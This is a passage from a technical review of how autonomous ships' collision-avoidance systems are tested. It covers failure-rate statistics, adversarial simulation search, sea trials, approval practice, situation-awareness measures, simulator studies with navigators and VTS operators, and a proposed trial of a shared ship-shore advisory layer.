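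The heading error barely changed in the first study because this error measured how well the ship followed its plan, and the ship followed a poor plan accurately. A tester would have needed to know the size of the turn and the number of false warnings to see the problem.

One encounter is too few to show how the system generally performs in bad weather. The waves were also modest for a test labelled severe. The researchers conclude that performance is sensitive to the seabed, but their published comparisons vary only the weather and the radar.

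Sensor errors can also bring ships closer together. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, simulated a crossing and a head-on encounter 1,000 times each at several levels of position error. In the crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres without error to about 330 metres when the typical error was 8 metres or more. In the head-on encounter, it fell from 374 to about 365 metres. The average crossing with 8 metres or more of error would pass a test that required 300 metres but fail one that required 350, which is a good reason to set the required distance before seeing the results.

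The ship also made more course changes of over 10 degrees as the errors grew. Even with perfect data, it made about seven such changes in the crossing, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the collision-avoidance method. They call the 10-degree threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Their simulator had no wind, waves or shallow water, and the position errors were not based on measurements of real sensors. But a designer can learn from repeated runs like these, and not from a single run, how accurate the sensors must be for a particular planner.

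### What 55 clean runs prove

Suppose a system completes 55 encounters without a collision. If the true chance of a collision in each is p, the chance of 55 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁵. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/55) = 0.053

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. One collision in the 55 would raise the limit to about 8%.

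This is a weak guarantee. A ship that has 1,000 encounters a year could, at a rate of 5.3%, have 53 collisions a year. Ruling out lower rates takes many more clean runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

For the same ship, the last row corresponds to one collision in 100 years. No sea trial could include 300,000 encounters, but a fast simulator might.

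Even the 5% limit holds only if the tester drew the encounters at random from the traffic the ship will meet. DNV chose its 55 encounters deliberately, using past traffic situations, interviews with navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. Thirty-five of them involve three other ships, a share that may not match any real waterway. The limit also assumes that nobody adjusted the system after seeing these encounters, but the pre-screening procedure requires developers to correct the software until it passes all 55. Testing then ends only when the system has a clean record, so that record is not a random sample of the system's behaviour.

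To obtain a valid limit, a tester could list the encounters in a year of AIS data from the operating area, draw a fresh random sample and run each one once. The randomly generated and AIS-derived encounters in the Robosys tests may come closer to this than the 55 do, but the announcement does not give their number or MARIN's selection method. AIS data also omit many small craft, and the tracks show how ships responded to a ship with a human crew. A simulated target that repeats its recorded track will not react if the autonomous ship acts differently from the crewed one.

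Løvoll and colleagues simulated the same crossing 1,000 times with noise. The results support a tight limit on the failure rate in that crossing, but not in other encounters.

### Searching for collisions

Finding rare failures by random sampling takes many simulations. Adaptive stress testing searches for them directly, by letting a program control part of the simulated world and rewarding it when the system under test fails. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026) applies this method to collision avoidance. The program steers two target ships and has no access to the internals of own ship's software, so a tester could use it on a commercial product whose code is secret.

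Each run works as follows:

1. The ships set off on straight routes produced by DNV's Ship Traffic Generator.
2. After 250 seconds, the program chooses a new waypoint for each target, at most 30 degrees off its current leg.
3. When a target comes within 300 metres of its waypoint, the program chooses the next one, up to five per ship.
4. If own ship reaches its destination safely, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the targets missed. A collision carries no penalty.

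The program also loses points for abrupt changes of direction, which keeps the targets' tracks fairly smooth. It learned by trial and error over 10 million decisions, using 100 traffic cases. The researchers then counted the collisions it could cause in the same 100 cases:

| How own ship avoids others | What the search program had trained against | Collisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | Starboard turns | 68 |
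| Turns to port | Starboard turns | 19 |
| Turns to either side, depending on the version | Both | 55 for each version |

The search program had learned to exploit starboard turns, so the drop from 68 to 19 does not show that turning to port is safer. After more training, the program caused collisions with the version that turns to port too. A low count can therefore mean either that the system is good or that the search is poor. Testers who reuse a search program on updated software need to retrain the search program before trusting the result.

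Results varied between training runs. The researchers trained their preferred version, which uses a memory of earlier observations, five times and found between 64 and 69 collisions each time. A version without memory found between 58 and 71, so memory mainly made the results more consistent. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

The system under test could respond to only one ship at a time, which made it easy to cause a collision. The study shows that the search can find collisions caused by a known weakness, but not that it would find an unknown weakness in a better system. Some of the collisions may also have been hard for anyone to avoid, since the targets were trying to intercept own ship. In some of the other cases, the targets were too slow or too far away to reach own ship, so the lack of a collision is not evidence that the system performed well.

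The 68% figure is also not an estimate of how often the ship would collide at sea, because that depends on how often real ships follow such tracks, and the penalty for abrupt turns is only a rough substitute for knowing this. The tracks themselves are the useful output. Developers can replay each one, find out why the system failed, correct it and keep the encounter as a permanent test for later versions. Robustness scores can guide the same kind of search, because a small change to an encounter that scored 0.01 may produce one that scores below zero.

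### From simulator to sea

*Autonomous COLREGs Compliant Ship Navigation, Using Bridge Simulators and an Unmanned Vessel* (Mediavilla Varas, Caharija and colleagues, 2016) describes a cautious sequence of planned sea trials for an 11-metre uncrewed craft. In the first stage, the real craft would avoid simulated ships in open water. In the second, it would avoid real boats that transmitted their exact GPS positions. It would not rely on its own sensors until the third stage.

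The sequence helps testers find the cause of a failure. In the first stage, the targets and their positions are known exactly, so if the craft passes too close, the simulated model of its own motion is a likely cause. A failure that appears only in the third stage suggests a problem with the sensors. Testers can also use the first stage to simulate near-collisions that would be too dangerous with real ships. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel tested the collision-avoidance function of an autonomous track control system this way.

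Sea trials are too few to measure a low failure rate. Their main purpose is to check the simulator. Some of the same encounters are run at sea and in simulation, and the passing distances and timing of turns are compared. If these differ, even thousands of simulated runs may not show how the real ship would behave.

### What approval requires

Classification societies and flag states ask for a documented case that a system is safe in its intended use, but they have not agreed on a minimum score for all systems. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, DNV expects authorities to continue assessing projects one by one, with risk assessment, documentation and validation as the evidence.

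The Japanese classification society ClassNK, for example, issued a technology qualification statement for a program that predicts ships' movements and plans how to avoid collisions and groundings. According to Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first technology qualification statement to Japan Marine Science*, ClassNK examined what was new about the technology, the risk assessment, the simulation tests and the validation of the results. Such a statement covers the program's core functions, but a ship that uses the program still needs evidence about its own sensors, handling and operating area.

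The evidence needed also depends on what the system is allowed to do. DNV's class notations for autonomous ships record the functions it has approved. They distinguish decision support from supervised autonomy, and one ship can have both for different parts of a voyage. A crew can reject bad advice, but a system that steers the ship needs stronger proof that it will act correctly or that something else will catch its errors. Whatever catches those errors must not fail for the same reason as the steering system. When DNV tested a risk assessment method for the European Maritime Safety Agency, judging this independence took considerable effort.

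DNV's stated goal is for autonomous ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but it leaves final approval to the flag and coastal states. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, all at DNV, report that case-by-case qualification has led to inconsistent interpretations of what is safe enough. DNV also wrote the 55 encounters and one of the main sets of scoring formulas, so an outside check on how it encoded the rules would be valuable when it uses them to assess a ship.

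Experience with the voluntary MASS Code may lead to common requirements. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains that governments will submit data on the Code's use, which the IMO will analyse to find where it needs changes. The IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version in 2028 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The data would be most useful for collision avoidance if they included the number of encounters as well as the accidents, because calculating a failure rate requires both.

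## Assessing ships, operators and shared layer together

DNV's encounters and MARIN's testbed test the collision-avoidance software of one ship. A shared layer adds people and messages, which can fail even if each ship's software has passed its test. To prevent a collision, the layer has to find a contradiction, its message has to arrive in time, someone has to understand and accept it, and the ship has to manoeuvre. If each step independently works 95% of the time, all four work 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

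In practice, the failures would probably occur together, because heavy traffic produces more contradictions, loads the radio links and leaves people less time to read. The average success rate could then be higher than 81%, but the system would fail mainly in heavy traffic, when ships need it most.

Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *From Ship to Shore*, interviewed six experienced pilots who were training to advise ships from the shore instead of boarding them. They were the only people qualified for this work at their Scandinavian port. One said that a pilot on board notices at once when the wind increases, while a pilot ashore needs time to work out what has happened. Others could not tell whether an odd reading came from the ship or from faulty data, or found it hard to know which of several nearby ships to call first. One described concentrating so closely on a few numbers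 that they missed other things. A correct message about one ship could similarly cause a VTS operator to miss trouble elsewhere, which a test of the message alone would not reveal.

### Measuring what people know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests people's knowledge during a simulation. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about all three levels of awareness. For example, the researcher might ask where the nearest ship is, which ship must give way and how close the two will pass. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

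Freezing a simulation of the Helge Ingstad's approach and asking the officers which nearby objects were moving would have exposed their mistake. But a question about the lights might also have made them look again, which would have changed the rest of the run. SAGAT also depends on memory. An officer who can read a distance from the radar in a second may not remember it when the screen goes blank. In a trial with several ships and a VTS, every station has to freeze at once, which cuts off any radio conversation in progress.

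The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the interruption by asking people to rate themselves afterwards. Its usual version has ten questions, grouped into the demands of the situation, the attention a person could supply and how well the person understood what was happening. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The method is quick and works at sea as well as in a simulator. However, it measures only how aware people feel. The frigate's officers were certain that the tanker was stationary, so they might well have rated their understanding highly.

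Neither technique shows how information moves between people and equipment. Network methods do this by recording who holds each piece of information and who passes it to whom. One simple measure is density, the share of possible links that the parties actually use:

density = links used / [n(n − 1)]

Four parties have 12 possible one-way links, so if they use six, the density is 0.5.

Sharma and Nazir (2017), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in pilotage operations*, propose methods for assessing situation awareness across the captain, pilot and duty officer who bring a ship into port. Their paper is theoretical and has no participants. They recommend a propositional network, a diagram that links pieces of information such as the rate of turn and the rudder order. Researchers can then mark which person or instrument uses each piece at each stage. They also recommend measuring individuals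 as well as the team, and counting communications, because earlier research found that teams that communicated more performed better.

They acknowledge that counting messages does not show whether the messages were relevant or accurate. It also misses tacit communication. A captain may learn what the pilot intends by noticing a new rudder order, without being told.

A network can also appear to work when nobody uses the information in it. According to Praetorius and colleagues, the investigation into the grounding of the Maria M, described earlier, concluded that the VTS operator should have reacted to the information available. A network diagram would show that the operator had received this information, but only questioning the operator would reveal that they had not put it together.

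### Scoring a machine's picture

An autonomous ship's software can answer the same questions as its human colleagues without being interrupted, because it can log its picture continuously. Researchers can compare each entry with the simulator's true state:

- Perception: how many vessels the software missed or invented, and how far its positions, courses and speeds were from the true values.
- Comprehension: whether it identified the type of vessel, the encounter and own ship's role correctly.
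- Projection: how far its predicted positions and passing distances were from the correct ones.

Projection must be scored carefully because a successful warning changes what happens next. If the software predicts a collision and the crew turns away, the prediction was still right. To score predictions that assume no manoeuvre, the researcher can copy the simulation when the prediction is made, run the copy forward with every ship holding its course and speed, and compare the prediction with the result. Predictions of what other ships will do should be scored against the tracks they actually follow.

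The score should also penalise misplaced confidence. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Suppose the lights ahead belong to a ship. Software that gives a ship a probability of 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Software that gives a platform 90% and a ship only 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Lower scores are better, so a confident wrong estimate is penalised more than an uncertain one.

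People can also state their confidence during a SAGAT freeze, which allows a direct comparison. Researchers should score each party against the truth before measuring how well the parties agree, since all the parties may share the same mistake.

### More contact between ship and shore

Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg took part in three simulator studies that resemble parts of the full arrangement. The first used a network of 12 linked simulators in seven countries. More than 500 mariners steered ships through the south-western Baltic and the English Channel while VTS operators in Gothenburg and Southampton monitored them. Aylward and colleagues analysed the VTS side.

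For two weeks in 2017 and 2018, ships and shore could communicate only by VHF radio. For another two weeks they could also exchange text messages and routes, and 16 VTS operators took part. An observer counted the contacts between ships and the VTS:

| | Radio only | Radio, chat and routes |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 313 | 449 |
| Contacts by radio | 313 | 192 |
| Started by a ship | 153 | 132 |
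| Started by the VTS | 160 | 317 |

With the new services, the VTS started nearly twice as many contacts. Operators sent 110 suggested routes and often used chat to explain them. But in the first two weeks project members had staffed the VTS instead of the 16 operators, so the change of staff may explain some of the difference. The operators may also have used the services more because the services were new.

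This was a clear success by number of communications, but that number is not a sufficient measure of teamwork. The VTS operators rated chat favourably, but the bridge teams gave it more negative feedback than any other service, because it was awkward to use and distracted them from the windows and instruments. Chat is also private, whereas every ship nearby can hear a VHF call, so a chat message to one ship may deprive others of information they used to overhear. An assessment only at the VTS would have missed both problems.

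### Wider passes and more broken rules

The second study, *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (2020), also by Aylward and colleagues, tested route exchange between ships. Twenty-four navigators worked in groups of three, each in charge of one ship. Each group sailed six encounters in daylight, calm weather and good visibility. For some of these, the chart display also showed the next seven waypoints of the other ships' routes and could predict where two ships would meet. The researchers ran every encounter both with and without this function, using different navigators:

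| | Without routes | With routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when a ship acted | 3.6 nautical miles | 4.1 nautical miles |
| Average passing distance after the action | 0.9 nautical miles | 1.1 nautical miles |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |

In 96% of the questionnaires they completed after using the routes, participants said the routes had improved their awareness. Route exchange looks beneficial by that measure and by passing distance, but harmful by compliance with the rules. Aylward's thesis shows that eight of the 11 breaches occurred in crossings, where a ship's role matters most. Navigators may have relied on the displayed routes to choose a convenient pass instead of the one the rules required.

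The researchers counted any action against the rules within 3.5 nautical miles and 12 minutes of the closest approach as a breach, even if the ships had agreed on it by radio. No ships collided, and the project's navigation expert did not think the breaches had reduced safety. There was too little data for a statistical test. But an autonomous ship that expects others to follow the COLREGs could be surprised by an informal arrangement between two crews, so a trial in mixed traffic has to record both the distance between ships and their compliance with the rules.

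After the day's runs, 14 of the 24 navigators rated the risk of relying too much on the routes as high or extremely high. Aylward and colleagues concluded that awareness ratings collected after a run were not enough to judge whether the function made navigation safer.

### Advice to three ships at once

In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) tested software that recommends manoeuvres. Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, seven of them final-year students. Each encounter involved three crewed ships, and the groups completed 10 runs without the software and 11 with it. Before each run, participants had ten minutes to study the traffic and write down what they would do and what they expected the other ships to do. This resembles a SAGAT question about projection, except that the screens stayed on.

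In 73% of cases, the participants' plans were similar to the software's first recommendation. However, 39% of their predictions about the other ships were wrong. Most participants still kept roughly to their own plans, partly because a wrong prediction did not always affect the manoeuvre they needed. The researchers judged that the software had probably changed what the navigator did in 11 of 29 cases.

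One encounter shows how advice that is good for each ship separately can be bad for all of them together. Ships Alpha and Bravo were approaching head-on from 12 nautical miles apart while Alpha was overtaking a third ship. The software on Alpha's bridge suggested a turn to port, away from the third ship and the land. The software on Bravo's bridge suggested a turn to starboard, as Rule 14 would require. If both ships had followed this advice, they would have turned towards the same side and might have created a new crossing encounter.

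Both bridges had the same program. Each copy calculated its recommendation as if the other ship would hold its course, without using the other copy's recommendation. A shared layer that received both recommendations could detect the conflict before either ship turned. This is a strong practical argument for such a layer, but Weber and colleagues did not test one.

### Trust in a ship that seems to steer itself

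The Chalmers studies had no autonomous ship. Song simulated one for an experiment on trust by having an experienced operator steer it behind the scenes. Twenty-six seafarers watched the simulated ship, a 225-metre bulk carrier, meet a container ship crossing from starboard. The bulk carrier always avoided a collision, either by turning to starboard when the ships were 2, 1 or 0.5 nautical miles apart, which Song called early, standard and imminent, or by turning to port at 1 nautical mile.

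After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five stages of the encounter. The averages ranged only from 3.6 to 3.9. Trust fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. Trust was significantly higher for the standard turn to starboard than for the turn to port, which suggests that seafarers care about the rules even when a manoeuvre ends safely. Lasting differences between individuals explained more of the variation in trust than the manoeuvre, the stage and the participants' recorded backgrounds combined.

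Song also concludes that turning too early or too late reduces trust, but the only significant difference the thesis reports between manoeuvres is between port and starboard turns. The "standard" turn was itself late, because at the ships' speeds, 1 nautical mile on a collision course leaves less than four minutes. Under the example limits Pedersen and colleagues proposed, the container ship would already have had to act. The thesis is also unclear about the groups, because its table lists two groups of 20 people in each phase although only 26 took part.

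Song then used the ratings to build a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on a few others. It divides trust into low, medium and high, and links the five stages in a chain. With T₁ to T₅ for trust at each stage, it amounts to:

P(T₁, …, T₅) = P(T₁ | background) · P(T₂ | T₁) · P(T₃ | T₂, direction, timing) · P(T₄ | T₃) · P(T₅ | T₄, competence, safety)

The vertical bar means "given". Background covers age, experience and type of vessel, and competence and safety are the participant's overall judgements of the ship. For the evasive manoeuvre, the model's probability of high trust is greatest after a standard turn to starboard (28%), and its probability of low trust is greatest after the turn to port (33%).

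These percentages describe the experiment better than they predict what other seafarers would think. If all 26 participants rated all four manoeuvres, there were 104 sets of ratings. The third stage alone has 12 combinations of manoeuvre and previous trust, an average of about nine sets for each. Song does not report a test on new participants.

High trust also does not prove good judgement. The participants could not take control, and the ship always avoided a collision. A useful operator's trust depends on whether the system is right, and measuring this requires a system that is sometimes wrong.

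### A trial of the shared layer

Accident records cannot yet replace such a trial. *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* (2022), a review of research on human-machine teams, used an uncrewed aircraft accident as its case study because its authors knew of no suitable accident involving an autonomous ship.

A trial would need at least four people in linked simulators: two officers on a crewed ship, a remote operator responsible for an autonomous ship, and a VTS operator. The autonomous ship should run its real planner. The VTS should be included because it often has more information and better awareness than any single ship in its area, as IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, recognises in a draft guideline. The encounters could include the two scripted Delft cases, a slow tanker in front of a brightly lit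 terminal, and the head-on meeting that Weber and colleagues used.

Each team would work under four conditions:

- Off: the layer records everyone's picture but sends nothing.
- On: it sends correct messages immediately.
- Wrong: most messages are correct, but one relies on an old position or a misread rule.
- Delayed: the messages are correct but arrive 90 seconds late.

Crews would have to enter what they believe, for example by marking an object on the chart as a ship or a platform. They should do this in the "off" condition too, because marking an object may itself prompt an officer to check it, and that benefit could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the layer's messages.

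A team that met the same encounter twice would recognise it. The teams should therefore rotate through the conditions, so that each team sees each encounter only once:

| Team | Encounter A | Encounter B | Encounter C | Encounter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | On | Wrong | Delayed |
| 2 | On | Wrong | Delayed | Off |
| 3 | Wrong | Delayed | Off | On |
| 4 | Delayed | Off | On | Wrong |

The next four teams would repeat the pattern with the encounters in a different order. Nobody should know which condition applies, because people who expect an error will look for one.

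| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Passing distance | The smallest distance between any two ships, including those that received no message |
| Time to detect a disagreement | The time from when two recorded beliefs first conflict until someone mentions the conflict or corrects a belief |
| Wrong advice accepted | The share of wrong recommendations that a ship carries out |
| Correct advice refused | The share of correct recommendations that a ship declines or ignores |
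| Workload | A rating after each run, and the time taken to notice an unrelated event, such as a ship dragging its anchor elsewhere |

How often a crew refuses correct advice and how often it accepts wrong advice only make sense when assessed together, because a crew that obeys every message never refuses correct advice but also accepts every error. An unrelated event elsewhere in the area tests whether the shared layer has drawn the VTS operator's attention away from the rest of the traffic.

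The results could also show how reliable the layer has to be. Let p₀ be the share of encounters that end in a near miss with the layer off, p₁ the share with correct advice and p₂ the share with wrong advice. If a fraction q of the advice is wrong, the layer reduces near misses only if:

q < (p₀ − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

Suppose the three shares are 10%, 4% and 34%. The layer is then worth having only if less than 6/30, or 20%, of its advice is wrong. The true limit may be lower, because crews who rarely see wrong advice may become more willing to accept it. A short trial in which errors are fairly common would underestimate this effect.

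The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough teams. Members of a team influence one another, so each team counts as one result. If 5 of 20 teams accepted the wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate would run from about 9% to 49%, and even that precision would take 80 participants.

Published studies have already tried several parts of the design:

| Part of the trial | Closest study | What it lacked |
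|---|---|---|
| The same encounters with and without support | Weber and colleagues; Aylward and colleagues' route study | A layer that compares the ships' pictures |
| Crewed ships and VTS operators together | Aylward and colleagues' VTS study | An autonomous ship and a measure of accurate awareness |
| A ship that appears autonomous | Song | Any chance for participants to intervene |
| Passing distance and compliance | Aylward and colleagues' route study | Enough data for statistics |
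| Accepting or refusing advice | Jose and colleagues | More than four officers, and errors in the target positions |
| Workload | Veitch and colleagues compared one ship with three; van de Merwe varied transparency | Several parties receiving linked advice |

None of these experiments gave people deliberately wrong or delayed messages from a shared layer, or measured how long a team took to notice that its members disagreed. Researchers could start studying both before the software is finished by having a hidden person send scripted messages, much as Praetorius and colleagues did with their VTS assistant. They could then set the exact content and delay of each message. A later trial would have to use the real layer, because a script cannot show which errors the software would make or how often.
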